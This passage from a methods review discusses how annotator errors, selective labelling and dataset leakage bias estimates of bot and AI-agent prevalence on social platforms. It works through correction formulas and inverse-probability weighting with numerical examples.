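In *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*, Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017) ran a much harder test, asking 247 crowd workers to classify Twitter accounts that the researchers had already labelled. Three workers judged each account, and the majority decided its classification. The accounts included "traditional" spambots, which repeatedly posted job offers, and "social" spambots, which had stolen photographs and invented biographies, and mixed ordinary posts with promotion of a candidate for mayor of Rome, a phone app or products on Amazon.

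| Type of account | Number | Majority label correct | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional spambots | 1,516 | 91% | 0.007 |
| Social spambots | 1,393 | 24% | 0.186 |
| Genuine accounts | 1,377 | 92% | 0.410 |

Measured by kappa, workers agreed more on the social spambots, most of which they misclassified, than on the traditional spambots, most of which they identified correctly. Kappa for the traditional spambots was near zero, which Cresci and colleagues misread as showing that workers "rarely agreed" about them. If each worker recognised 82% of these accounts and the mistakes were independent, a pair would agree on about 70% of them and the majority would be right on about 91%, as happened in the study. Kappa would still be zero, because every account in the group was a bot, so the disagreements were random mistakes and one worker's answer did not help predict another's.

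Majority voting probably made the labels of the social spambots worse. If each worker had a 32% chance of recognising such an account, a majority vote of three workers would recognise only 24% of them, because at least two workers would have to be right. Workers caught 51% of the bots that advertised Amazon products but only 8% of those that promoted the Roman candidate.

The researchers made their own labels by comparing the timelines of many accounts side by side, which exposed groups that retweeted the same politician within minutes, whereas the crowd workers saw one account at a time. Yang and Menczer also found that the fox8 accounts were detectable through their coordination. Comparing accounts should therefore help annotators find agents that one operator runs in large numbers, but it won't help with an agent that works alone. It can also favour detectors that use the same kind of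 evidence as the labels. In Cresci and colleagues' tests on the accounts that promoted the candidate, the best detector, at 97.6% accuracy, was one that looks for accounts with similar sequences of behaviour.

*The Rise of Social Bots* (2014) describes an earlier experiment with profiles from Facebook and the Chinese network Renren, in which crowd labelling also hardly ever misclassified a person as a bot, although the average worker did poorly alone. Annotators who seldom suspect anyone will produce a sample of agents that is fairly free of humans, but they will mislabel many agents as human.

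Bots that use language models seem to produce the same pattern. In *LLMs Among Us*, Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner (2024) created 30 bots that ran on GPT-4, Llama 2 or Claude 2 and had them discuss world politics with students on a Mastodon server. The students then marked the accounts they thought were bots. In 36 survey forms, 26 students classified only 42% of accounts correctly.

That is worse than tossing a coin, but the mix of accounts explains much of it. Each form listed about 15 bots and, on average, six people, so a student who marked every account as a bot would have scored about 71%. The students marked few accounts. They caught 21% to 25% of the bots, depending on the model, and seem to have wrongly marked only about one person in ten. (This assumes that the paper's 55% rate of missed bots is a share of all answers, the reading that fits its other figures.) On a platform where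 one account in ten is an agent, the same students would be right about 83% of the time but still miss more than three-quarters of the agents.

The experiment was unusually hard in some respects, because the students had to play characters from the same written descriptions as the bots, and the accounts had no photographs or biographies. Anyone a student left unmarked counted as "human", even if the student had no opinion. The models are also several generations old. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), which used Reddit-style discussions, participants failed to identify the human conversation in 39% of cases, and longer conversations didn't help significantly. Many said the AI conversations were too polite and lacked slang, but an operator may be able to change that with a short instruction.

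### Annotators who use chatbots every day

Annotators who often use language models for writing can be much better at recognizing AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, asked people to judge articles of up to 1,000 words, half of them written by AI. Four annotators who didn't use language models for writing identified 57% of the AI articles and mislabeled 52% of the human ones as AI, which is close to guessing. Five who often used them for writing identified 93% and mislabeled 4%. The majority vote of these five was wrong on one of 300 articles, even though some had been reworded to avoid detection.

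The inexperienced annotators were nearly as confident as the experts, averaging 4.0 out of 5 against 4.4, so asking annotators how sure they are is a poor substitute for testing them. The inexperienced annotators treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, while the experts knew which words and sentence patterns chatbots overuse.

Individual experts could still fail badly. One caught at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three rounds, but only 17% of those written by OpenAI's o1-pro, and none when o1-pro's articles were also made to sound human. The majority vote remained accurate because the other four experts didn't share this weakness. A study that relied on this expert alone would have mislabeled most of the o1-pro articles, and the first three rounds would not have revealed the problem.

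Russell and colleagues make no claim about social media posts, where an annotator may have ten words to judge instead of several hundred. The models they used date from 2024, so their figures may not hold for current ones. Recognising AI text also doesn't show whether a model runs the account. Researchers should test experts on whole accounts before using them to count agents. Some of the test accounts should be run by current agents that the researchers operate themselves, and others by people they have observed. The test should include difficult accounts, which Wan and colleagues deliberately left out of their standard set.

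### Suspicion of political opponents

Hays and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that annotators are also systematically biased towards believing that accounts with opinions opposed to their own are bots. They also point out that neither the standard Twitter datasets nor the wider literature provides robust evidence that people label bots well.

If annotators share a political view, a majority vote won't remove their political bias, because they will tend to suspect the same accounts. Their agreement may also make the labels look reliable. A researcher could then conclude that agents mostly support one party when the difference comes partly from the annotators' bias. Assigning annotators with different politics to each account would turn some of these shared errors into visible disagreements. Researchers could also compare how often annotators suspect known humans from each side of being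 agents.

### What random label errors do to measured sensitivity

Even unbiased labeling mistakes distort a detector's measured error rates. Suppose the group studying the example platform switches to a better detector, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and tests it on 1,000 random accounts, of which 100 are agents. The accounts' labels are 82% accurate.

| | Accounts | Labelled "agent" | Labelled "agent" and flagged |
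|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 100 | 82 | 73.8 |
| People | 900 | 162 | 8.1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 244 | 81.9 |

Measured sensitivity is 81.9 / 244, or 0.34, although the detector catches 90% of agents. It is this low because two-thirds of those labeled as agents are people, and the detector correctly leaves most of them unflagged. In a sample with 500 agents and 500 people, annotators would correctly label 410 agents and mislabel 90 people as agents. Measured sensitivity would then be (369 + 4.5) / 500, or 0.75.

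In general, if p is the share of agents in the sample and a is the accuracy of the labels,

measured Se = [p × a × Se + (1 − p)(1 − a)(1 − Sp)] / [p × a + (1 − p)(1 − a)].

The numerator counts the agents and people that are both labelled "agent" and flagged, and the denominator counts all accounts labelled "agent". The formula assumes that, once an account's true status is fixed, the annotators' mistakes are independent of the detector's. Multiplying a by Se therefore assumes that annotators are as likely to recognise an agent that the detector misses as one that it catches. Likewise, the formula assumes that they mislabel flagged and unflagged people equally often.

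The errors also reduce measured specificity, to 0.93 in the random sample and 0.80 in the balanced one. The detector flags 13.5% of the platform's accounts. Correcting that figure with the rates from the random sample gives 24.4%, which is the share of the sample that annotators called agents, but the true share is 10%. The balanced sample gives a worse estimate despite its higher measured sensitivity. Its specificity implies that the detector would flag 20% of accounts if none were agents, which is more than it actually flags, so the corrected share is negative.

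Three independent annotators would raise label accuracy to 0.91, but measured sensitivity in the random sample would still be only 0.51. When agents are rare, people make up much of the "agent" group even if annotators mislabel only a small share of them. Researchers who know how accurate their annotators are can calculate the detector's true rates from the measured ones. A later section covers models that estimate annotator accuracy without true labels.

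Label errors also limit how good any detector can look. A perfect detector would appear only 91% accurate if 9% of the labels were wrong. Wan and colleagues trained a detector on their workers' majority labels, and it matched 85% of such labels in testing. Some of the mismatches may have been the workers' mistakes.

### Annotators who use the detector's cues

Errors that annotators share with the detector make it look better, unlike random errors, which make it look worse. The original detector catches 59 of every 100 agents. If annotators look for the same signs as the detector, they may recognise all 59 but only 11 of the 41 it misses. Measured sensitivity would then be 59 / 70, or 0.84. If the annotators made no mistakes about people, the corrected share would fall from 10% to 7%.

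Albadi and colleagues judged the detector Botometer against scores from two annotators who had learned what bots look like partly from Botometer's own results. The annotators studied the 50 accounts that Botometer had scored highest, accounts flagged by another tool, and descriptions in earlier research. They then drew up a list of suspicious signs and scored 450 accounts against it. Annotators trained this way learn most about bots that detectors already catch. Even so, Botometer's rank correlation with their scores was only moderate, at 0.43, so the shared cues didn't guarantee that it would do well.

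The new detector, trained on the same scores, had a larger advantage. The annotators' checklist of signs included never replying to other accounts, using several hashtags in each tweet and posting many links. The detector's inputs included the share of replies and the average numbers of hashtags and links. The share of replies was the most informative input in a version that used the content and type of tweets. The new detector outperformed Botometer by a wide margin, but part of that margin probably came from learning the signs on the annotators' checklist.

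In Varol and colleagues' study, the annotators agreed with the detector more often (79%) than with one another (75%). The researchers took this as a reason to trust both. If all the errors were independent, the detector would have to be about 91% accurate, which is better than the annotators. But the same pattern would appear if the annotators and the detector relied on the same cues, and researchers can't tell which explanation is right from agreement rates alone. They can reduce the risk of shared cues by hiding the detector's score from annotators and giving them evidence that the detector doesn't use, such as a long conversation when the detector relies on timing.

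### What happens when researchers drop disputed cases

Researchers often discard accounts that annotators can't agree on. This improves the labels if mistakes are random. Two independent annotators who are each 82% accurate are right on about 95% of the accounts they agree on. But disagreements are rarely random, because some accounts are much harder to judge than others, and a detector may also be less accurate on those accounts.

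Suppose that 60 of every 100 agents are easy to recognise and the detector catches 51 of them, but only 8 of the other 40. Its sensitivity is 0.59. If annotators can't agree on any of the hard 40 and the group drops them, measured sensitivity rises to 0.85, and the corrected share falls from 10% to 6.8%.

Dropping accounts that have no agreed label can remove a much larger share of one class than of the other. In Golzadeh and colleagues' study, 246 of the 5,082 commenters had no agreed label after the first round. In later rounds, 55 of these were labelled as bots and 109 as humans, and the other 82 were left out. Dropping all 246 at the start would have removed about 10% of the final set of bots but only 2% of the humans.

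Of the 82 they left out, 78 were people who used tools to generate some of their comments. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a literature review, also identifies accounts that alternate between human and automated behaviour as particularly difficult for annotators. Such accounts are likely to become more common as people let agents post for them some of the time, so a validation sample that excludes them will represent a shrinking share of the platform.

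Wan and colleagues kept only active Weibo accounts, partly because annotators couldn't judge the others reliably. This cut the sample from 100,000 accounts to 48,536. Their labels can support a claim about active accounts but can't be used to estimate an error rate for the excluded half.

Researchers can instead keep every disputed account and calculate the result twice, once labelling them all as agents and once labelling them all as human. For the GitHub commenters, the share of bots would be 12.0% in the first case and 10.4% in the second. If the two results are too far apart to support a conclusion, researchers need better evidence about those accounts.

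## How selective labels distort error rates and corrected counts

Every label source misses some kinds of agent. Declarations miss agents whose operators hide them, and honeypots miss agents that never approach strangers. These omissions don't bias the results if the detector catches the missing agents as often as the labelled ones. If it catches them less often, the measured sensitivity is too high and the corrected count is wrong, even when every label in the sample is right.

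### Sensitivity is an average over kinds of agent

On the example platform, 10,000 of the 100,000 accounts are agents, and the detector catches 59% of the agents. Suppose 2,000 of them declare themselves and 8,000 don't. The detector catches nearly all the declared agents, which make no effort to look human, but only half of the others.

| Kind of agent | Number | Sensitivity | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
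| Declared | 2,000 | 0.95 | 1,900 |
| Undeclared | 8,000 | 0.50 | 4,000 |
| All | 10,000 | 0.59 | 5,900 |

The rates of 0.95 and 0.50 are illustrative, because no published study seems to have measured one detector on both declared and undeclared AI agents from the same platform.

Overall sensitivity is the average of the two rates, weighted by each kind's share of the agents:

Se = 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.59.

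In a sample that contains only declared agents, their weight is 1, so the measured detection rate is 0.95. The error of 0.36 is the difference between the two detection rates (0.45) times the difference between the declared share in the sample (100%) and on the platform (20%). Ackerman and colleagues derived the same kind of product for clinical trials.

Ackerman and colleagues also assume that the validation sample covers the range of cases in the target population. A study whose oldest participant is fifty, for example, can't supply error rates for people over fifty. Likewise, a sample without undeclared agents can't show how often the detector catches them.

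A detector's performance can vary widely between kinds of case, such as texts written by different AI models. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) cites a test in which the detector Binoculars had an AUC of 55% on text by Claude, barely better than chance, but at least 88% on text by several other models. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) tested their detectors on 1,049 texts by DeepSeek V3.2, 761 by GPT-5.2 and 228 by Gemini 3 Pro. One detector missed few of the DeepSeek and Gemini texts but did badly on GPT-5.2. The paper reports results for each model separately. A pooled figure would have given DeepSeek about half the weight, only because the sample included more of its texts.

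Researchers who count agents rarely know the right weights, because they are trying to find out how many agents are undeclared. Suppose they can see the 2,000 declared agents and know the detector's specificity and its sensitivity on declared agents. The platform's 8,600 flags are still consistent with very different total numbers of agents, depending on how often the detector catches undeclared ones.

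| Sensitivity on undeclared agents | Number of undeclared agents | All agents, as a share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4,087 | 6.1% |
| 0.50 | 8,000 | 10.0% |
| 0.25 | 17,091 | 19.1% |

Scanning more accounts or labelling more declared agents can't show which row is right. For that, the group needs evidence about undeclared agents.

### Agents that are too easy to detect

If the group validates its detector only on declared agents, the corrected share is

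(0.086 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.056 / 0.92 = 6.1%.

The group reports about 6,100 agents instead of 10,000 because it assumes that the detector missed only 5% of them. The estimate is 61% of the true share (0.56 / 0.92), and this ratio stays the same however common agents are, as long as the mix doesn't change. The estimates can therefore still show relative changes over time correctly. If the true share doubled to 20%, the estimate would double to 12.2%.

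Comparisons over time fail when the mix of declared and disguised agents changes. Suppose the platform starts to restrict declared agents, and 1,000 of them drop their declarations and disguise themselves in response. If the detector now catches half of them, it flags 450 fewer accounts, and the corrected share falls from 6.1% to 5.6%. The group would report a decline even though the platform has as many agents as before.

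If the specificity is right, overstating sensitivity can't push this estimate below 5.8%, the result for a detector that misses nothing. Understating sensitivity can cause a much larger error. If researchers program their own agents to evade the detector and it catches only 20% of them, the corrected share is 0.056 / 0.17, or 33%. Testing on the most evasive agents is a sensible way to find a detector's weaknesses, but using the resulting sensitivity to correct a count can make the count far too high.

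### People who are too easy to classify

Specificity is also an average, taken over the kinds of non-agent. For the example detector it is 0.97 overall, but a sample of only ordinary users would give 0.99, as shown earlier. With the correct sensitivity and this inflated specificity, the corrected share is

(0.086 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.59 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.076 / 0.58 = 13.1%.

The numerator now subtracts only 1,000 flags as false alarms instead of 3,000. The other 2,000 false alarms are still counted as agents, and dividing by 0.58 raises them to about 3,400, because the formula adds missed agents in proportion to those the detector apparently caught. The larger denominator also lowers the original 10,000 by about 300, so the group overcounts agents by about 3,100.

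This error adds about three percentage points to the corrected share whether agents are common or rare, so the relative error is largest when they are rare. If agents make up 1% of accounts, the detector flags 3.56% of accounts, and the corrected share is 0.0256 / 0.58, or 4.4%, more than four times the true figure. On a platform with no agents at all, the group would report that 3.4% of accounts are agents.

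Collecting more labels of the same kind makes a biased estimate look more certain. Suppose the true share is 1% and the group tested its detector on 40,000 ordinary users instead of 400. The standard error of the estimated share would be about 0.3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from 3.8% to 5.0%, far above the true share.

People who are unusually hard to classify cause the opposite error. If the group measured a specificity of 0.95 on such people, the corrected share would be 0.036 / 0.54, or 6.7%, when the true share is 10%, and negative when the true share is 1%.

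Which people are hard to classify depends on the detector. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023) criticises a study for testing a widely used bot detector on members of the US Congress and Nobel laureates, saying this inflated the detector's false-positive rate. In TwiBot-2020, however, famous people are easy to classify because a rule can check whether the account is verified. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* cites a claim that text detectors produce disproportionately many false positives for non-native English speakers. A sample of mostly native speakers could therefore overstate a text detector's specificity on an international platform.

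A sample without scripted bots can also overstate specificity. Suppose that 2,000 of the example platform's 90,000 non-agents are scripted bots and that the detector flags 60% of them, which brings the total flagged to 9,740 accounts. If the group measured specificity only on people, it would still use 0.97 and would estimate the agent share at 12.0%. The scripted bots, which make up 2% of accounts, would have raised the estimate by two percentage points.

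### When the two errors partly cancel

A study can easily have both problems, for example by testing well-known products at their default settings against a small group of student volunteers. The group on the example platform would then use a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99 and report 0.076 / 0.94, or 8.1%. This is closer to 10% than the estimate with either error alone, because the inflated sensitivity lowers the estimate and the inflated specificity raises it.

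Write Se and Sp for the true rates, and Se′ and Sp′ for the measured ones. Putting the apparent share into the correction formula gives

reported share = [true share × (Se + Sp − 1) + (Sp′ − Sp)] / (Se′ + Sp′ − 1).

The next table applies this to the example detector, with one agent in five declared at every true share.

| True share | Apparent share | Only sensitivity inflated | Only specificity inflated | Both inflated |
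|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.6% | 0.6% | 4.4% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| 30% | 19.8% | 18.3% | 32.4% | 20.0% |

With both rates inflated, the errors cancel at a true share of 5.3%, so a correct result on one platform doesn't show that the error rates are right. The reported share is too high below that point and too low above it, which makes differences between platforms look smaller than they are. A platform with 30 times another's share of agents would appear to have only about seven times the share.

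### Ties between two agents

Some studies count ties between agents, such as replies from one agent to another. A detector identifies such a tie only if it flags both accounts. If it catches each agent independently with a probability of 0.59 and never flags a person, it finds 0.59², or 34.8%, of the ties.

Suppose the detector finds 3,481 of 10,000 true ties. Dividing 3,481 by the square of the correct sensitivity (0.59²) gives 10,000, but dividing by 0.95² gives 3,857, or 39% of the true number. Under the same assumptions, using 0.95 would give 62% of the true number of agents (0.59 / 0.95), so the mistake distorts a study of ties more than a count of agents.

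The loss also depends on which agents have ties. If every tie connects two undeclared agents, as in a network of disguised accounts that promote one another, the detector finds only a quarter of the ties. The wrong correction then recovers 28% of them.

Detection may not be independent either. Agents with the same operator may share a schedule and a prompt, so a detector could catch a whole group or miss all of it. If every tie is within such a group, the detector finds 59% of ties. Dividing the number of ties found by the square of the sensitivity then gives about 16,900 ties instead of the true 10,000, even if the sensitivity is correct.

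False alarms add ties to the detector's count that don't connect two agents. Suppose the platform has a million ties and accounts connect at random. About 10,000 of these ties connect two agents. The detector flags both accounts in 7,396 ties, but only 3,481 of those connect two agents. Each of the others includes at least one person.

Mistakes about who is connected to whom can also make influence look weaker than it is. Chao, Spiegelman and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation and inference for causal spillover effects in egocentric-network randomized trials*, studied HIV prevention trials in which one trained participant passes information on to a network of others. If researchers record only 80% of these others in the right network, the estimated effect of the training on them, measured as a difference in risk, is 80% of the true effect. The factor is 80% rather than 80% squared because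 the researchers know who received the training.

Chao and colleagues correct the estimate with a validation study that records both true and observed networks. They assume that the chance of a mistake doesn't depend on people's characteristics. That assumption could fail in a study of how agents influence people if undeclared agents are both harder to detect and more persuasive.

### What classifiers learned from Twitter datasets

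The example detector works on every kind of agent, though better on some than others. In 2023, Hays and colleagues found a more basic problem in Twitter bot datasets from 2011 to 2020. Classifiers could score well on a dataset by learning how its creators had collected the accounts.

Researchers trained decision trees that sorted accounts with at most four yes/no questions in a row, and compared their accuracy with that of the best published models. Of the ten datasets with a published accuracy, the tree came within five percentage points on seven and was eight or nine points behind on two. On the tenth, it was 22 points behind. That dataset's creators had identified bots by suspicious patterns in the timing of their retweets. The best published model used that timing, which the tree didn't have.

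Accuracy makes some of these trees look better than they are. In one dataset, ten of every eleven accounts are human, so a rule that labels every account human is 91% accurate. The tree was 96% accurate, but its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.79. But on five of the 11 datasets in the study, the trees' balanced accuracy was at least 0.90.

The questions often revealed how the data had been collected. In a popular dataset from 2017, the word "earthquake" was almost enough to separate humans from bots, because the human accounts came from the disaster project mentioned earlier. In the 2011 honeypot dataset, an important question was when the account was created. Hays and colleagues suggest that active spam accounts don't last long, so the honeypots caught mostly new ones.

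High scores from such simple rules could mean that bots are easy to recognise in general, or only that they are easy to recognise in these datasets. To find out, Hays and colleagues tested classifiers on datasets they hadn't been trained on. They used random forests, which combine many decision trees, and four features that most of the datasets share: the numbers of followers, accounts followed, tweets and lists. Most classifiers trained on one dataset did no better than guessing on another. Some did worse than guessing, which can happen if bots are the busiest accounts in one dataset and the quietest in the other.

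They then trained classifiers on all the datasets but one. The table gives balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 0.5.

| Dataset left out | On the datasets used for training | On the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| twibot-2020 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| feedback-2019 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| rtbust-2019 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| midterm-2018 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| stock-2018 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| cresci-2017 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
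| gilani-2017 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| cresci-2015 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| yang-2013 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| caverlee-2011 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

The classifiers did well on only three of the ten datasets. Hays and colleagues attribute these exceptions to user accounts that also appear in other datasets, or to similar collection and labelling methods.

A drop of this size would badly distort a corrected count. The denominator of the correction formula, Se + Sp − 1, equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. It is 0.56 for a balanced accuracy of 0.78, which the example detector also has, and 0.10 for the 0.55 on twibot-2020. If a researcher used 0.56 when the true value was 0.10, a rise of 20 percentage points in the share of bots would appear as a rise of 3.6 points.

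Simple decision trees could also identify which dataset an account came from. They assigned spam bots to one of seven datasets with a balanced accuracy of 0.75, compared with less than 0.15 for guessing. For human accounts from six datasets, balanced accuracy was 0.43, compared with less than 0.17 for guessing. Because human accounts also differ between datasets, a specificity measured on one dataset may not hold for another.

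These results are strong evidence that a detector can score well on the datasets by learning how their creators collected the accounts. The rules were simple and usually failed on other datasets, and several could be traced to a collection method. The results are weaker evidence against any particular detector, because bots differ between campaigns and a rule that correctly identifies bots from one campaign can fail on another.

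Cresci and colleagues, who include creators of some of these datasets, object that the trees exploited leaked information, such as whether Twitter had verified an account. They think it is unfair to compare such specialised rules with detectors built for general use. They also point out that the study tested only supervised detectors, which learn from labelled examples, not methods that look for groups of similar accounts.

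The objection about supervised detectors is valid and narrows the conclusion. The objection about leaked information is more a criticism of the datasets than of the study. If a simple rule can reach 98% by exploiting a leak, a complex detector's 99% on the same dataset is poor evidence that the detector recognises bots.

Cresci and colleagues also doubt that anyone could build a complete, unbiased bot dataset. Bots belong to botnets, each with its own peculiarities, and nobody knows how many botnets remain undiscovered or how large they are. Even a researcher who measured a detector's sensitivity on every known botnet would therefore not know how much weight to give each result when averaging them.

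### Later tests with language-model bots

No one seems to have repeated the full set of experiments on AI agents. Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*. They trained classifiers on 13 older datasets and tested them on TwiBot-2020 and on a dataset built around the fox8 botnet, whose accounts used ChatGPT. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for bots and for people, on a scale from 0 to 100.

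Four simple classifiers that used only profile data scored between 23 and 36 on the fox8 data, worse than a coin toss usually would. RoBERTa, a language model that used only the posts, scored 80 on the fox8 data but 49 on TwiBot-2020. A good result on one unfamiliar dataset therefore did not guarantee a good result on the other.

*TRACE-Bot* (2026) reports 98% accuracy for a detector trained and tested on different parts of the fox8 data, and 97.5% on another dataset of bots driven by language models. The 98% doesn't measure how well the detector would identify a botnet that wasn't in its training data. Comparing these results with those of Qiao and colleagues' simple classifiers doesn't isolate the effect of changing datasets either, because TRACE-Bot also uses the accounts' posts and behaviour.

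Qiao and colleagues' method did much better on unfamiliar data, scoring 94 on fox8 and 77 on TwiBot-2020. A language model first summarises each account's posts. Training then steers the classifier away from features that reveal an account's source dataset and towards treating bots from different datasets alike. Two versions without these training steps scored 70 and 89 on fox8, so it's unclear how much the steps add. The result shows that a classifier can work on new data, but fox8 is only one botnet, and a script may have determined its accounts' actions.

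Checking a detector on new, unlabelled accounts gives much weaker evidence. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) describes a classifier that scored 100 unlabelled accounts from TwiBot-2020. The highest scores went to accounts with almost no followers or posts and names such as Richard37226643. The verified account SHAQ, with 15.3 million followers, scored among the lowest. The paper rightly calls this only suggestive. Sensible scores for such obvious cases don't show how many well-disguised bots the classifier missed.

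Pudasaini and colleagues found that the performance of AI-text detectors can depend on the dataset they are trained on. Four classifiers trained on the PAN CLEF benchmark had F1 scores of 95 to 97 on it, but only 67 to 77 on another benchmark, COLING. Much of the human writing in PAN CLEF is fiction or comes from people whom researchers had asked to disguise their style, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise those texts in particular.

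Classifiers trained on COLING showed no such drop when tested on PAN CLEF. They scored 76 to 80 on COLING and 78 to 83 on PAN CLEF. Pudasaini and colleagues suggest that COLING's greater variety may have helped, though PAN CLEF may also be an easier test.

### The likely direction of error for each label source

Measured sensitivity is too high if the labelled agents are easier to detect than the platform's other agents, and too low if they are harder. The table gives the more likely direction of this error for each label source and a case where it could differ.

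| Label source | Agents it over-represents | Likely error in sensitivity | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and signatures | Agents of compliant operators, products with default settings | Too high | Too low for a detector that looks for signs of disguise |
| Leaked refusals | Agents of careless operators | Too high | Too low if people's jokes remain in the sample |
| Challenges | Capable agents that are willing to answer | Unclear | Too high if the detector can see the challenge pages |
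| Honeypots | Agents that roam, search or answer strangers | Too high | Too low if visits are too short for the detector |
| Agents run by researchers | Well-known products in simple tasks | Too high | Too low if researchers program them to evade detection |
| Suspension lists | Agents that the platform already catches | Too high | Too low if early removal leaves the detector little to examine |
| AI developers' logs | Agents on commercial models | Unclear | Too high for detectors trained on those models |
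| Human annotators | Agents that people recognise | Too high | Too low if the "agents" include many mislabelled people |
| Random audit with private records | None through selection | Small if reviewers are accurate | Too high if reviewers and detector miss the same agents |

Almost all of these directions rest on arguments about how agents and their operators behave. To measure them, researchers would have to compare a detector's sensitivity on agents from one source with its sensitivity on a representative set from the same platform, and they don't have such a set.

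The closest available measurements are of older bots. Varol and colleagues' detector performed better on honeypot data than on a later sample of active accounts. This is consistent with the table, but selection may explain only part of the difference.

The evidence on annotators is mixed. Crowd workers in the 2017 spambot test missed most of the human-like bots, so their labels would over-represent obvious ones. But the best detector in that study was highly accurate on the accounts the workers missed most often. If researchers had used the workers' labels as ground truth, many correctly detected bots would have counted as false alarms, and measured specificity would have been too low.

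The same selective labels can also bias two detectors' error rates in opposite directions. In the bot traffic that Venugopalan and colleagues bought, DataDome did far worse than BotD on one seller's requests and far better on another's. Labels from the first seller alone would therefore make BotD look better, and DataDome worse, than labels from both sellers would.

When the labelled agents were easy to detect, a researcher can present the corrected share as a lower bound only if the specificity used isn't too high for the platform's people and scripted bots. With the correct specificity, a true share of 10% becomes 6.1%. But if the people in the sample were also easy to classify, the corrected share can be too high, as when a true share of 1% becomes 2.7%.

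## Sampling designs and adjustments that reduce the bias

Researchers can avoid favoring accounts that are easy to label by drawing accounts at random from the target population and then finding the best available evidence about each one. They don't need to know the mix of declared and disguised agents in advance, but they do have to label every account they draw, including the hard ones. Depending on the account, the evidence may come from the platform's login records, the owner's logs, or annotators who read the account's whole history.

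Labeling a random sample takes a lot of work when agents are rare. A random 1,000 accounts from the example platform would include about 100 agents. If agents ran only 1% of accounts, the group would have to label 10,000 to find as many. Albadi and colleagues' annotators spent about 15 minutes on each account, so 10,000 would take 2,500 hours at that rate. Researchers therefore often label a larger share of the accounts the detector flags than of the rest, because agents are more common among flagged accounts.

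### Labelling more of the flagged accounts

Suppose the group labels 500 of the 8,600 flagged accounts and 500 of the 91,400 unflagged ones, choosing at random within each group.

| | All accounts | Labelled | Agents found | People found | Accounts that each label represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8,600 | 500 | 343 | 157 | 17.2 |
| Not flagged | 91,400 | 500 | 22 | 478 | 182.8 |

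If the group pools these labels without adjustment, its sample contains 365 agents and 635 people. The detector flagged 343 of the agents and left 478 of the people unflagged, so the estimated sensitivity is 0.94 and the estimated specificity is 0.75, although the true rates are 0.59 and 0.97. This verification bias arises because the group labelled one in 17 flagged accounts but only one in 183 unflagged ones, so flagged accounts are heavily over-represented among both the agents and the people.

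Because the group knows these sampling rates, it can count each labelled account as many times as the number of accounts it represents:

Se = (343 × 17.2) / (343 × 17.2 + 22 × 182.8) = 5,900 / 9,921 = 0.59

Sp = (478 × 182.8) / (478 × 182.8 + 157 × 17.2) = 87,378 / 90,079 = 0.97.

Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting because each weight is one divided by the account's chance of being sampled. The weighted labels also give the number of agents directly, about 9,900. As with a platform audit, the group therefore needs the correction formula only for later counts.

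Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a medical example in which weighting reverses the conclusion. Of 100 patients with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of 400 patients with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan's sensitivity is 91% and its specificity is 58%. After weighting, its sensitivity is 57% and its specificity is 91%.

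Varol and colleagues also used weights. They labelled 300 Twitter accounts from each tenth of their detector's scoring range. The detector correctly classified more than 90% of accounts scoring below 0.4, but only 60% to 80% of those scoring between 0.4 and 0.8. When they weighted each tenth by the number of Twitter accounts in it, overall accuracy was 86%.

### How much depends on 22 missed agents

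Each of the 22 agents in the unflagged group represents 183, so the estimate of missed agents depends on very few cases. The group could easily have contained 15 or 30 by chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.49 to 0.69 for sensitivity and from 8.2% to 11.6% for the share of agents. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the unflagged group, so labelling more flagged accounts would hardly reduce it.

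A simple random sample of 1,000 accounts would measure sensitivity as precisely as the equal split, with a standard error of about 0.05, because it would include about 41 missed agents. The equal split does reduce the standard error of specificity, from 0.006 to 0.002. If the group instead labelled about 175 flagged and 825 unflagged accounts, the standard error of sensitivity would fall to 0.04, and specificity would still be measured more precisely than in the random sample.

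Cronin and Vickers show that corrected sensitivity is unstable when very few missed cases are found. If their 40 biopsies after a normal scan had found one cancer instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 87%, and with none it would have been 100%. A published study of an HPV test found no missed cases and reported 100%, but a single missed case would have reduced that to 70%. By contrast, a study of heart scans found 32 missed cases and had a corrected sensitivity of 65%, which would have been 68% with 25 missed cases or 62% with 40.

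They call the standard corrections inadequate when there are few missed cases. Their simulations show that the main problem is imprecision, not bias. With 5,000 patients, a tenth of whom had a biopsy, the corrected AUC averaged 0.758, close to the true value of 0.750. But the middle 95% of results ranged from 0.577 to 0.860, and the confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time.

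Researchers can plan for this before labeling anything. In *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026) study algorithms that identify diseases from medical records. They check every patient the algorithm flags and a random sample of the others, sized to give the confidence interval they want. By similar arithmetic, the group would need about 2,000 unflagged accounts, four times as many, to measure sensitivity to within five percentage points.

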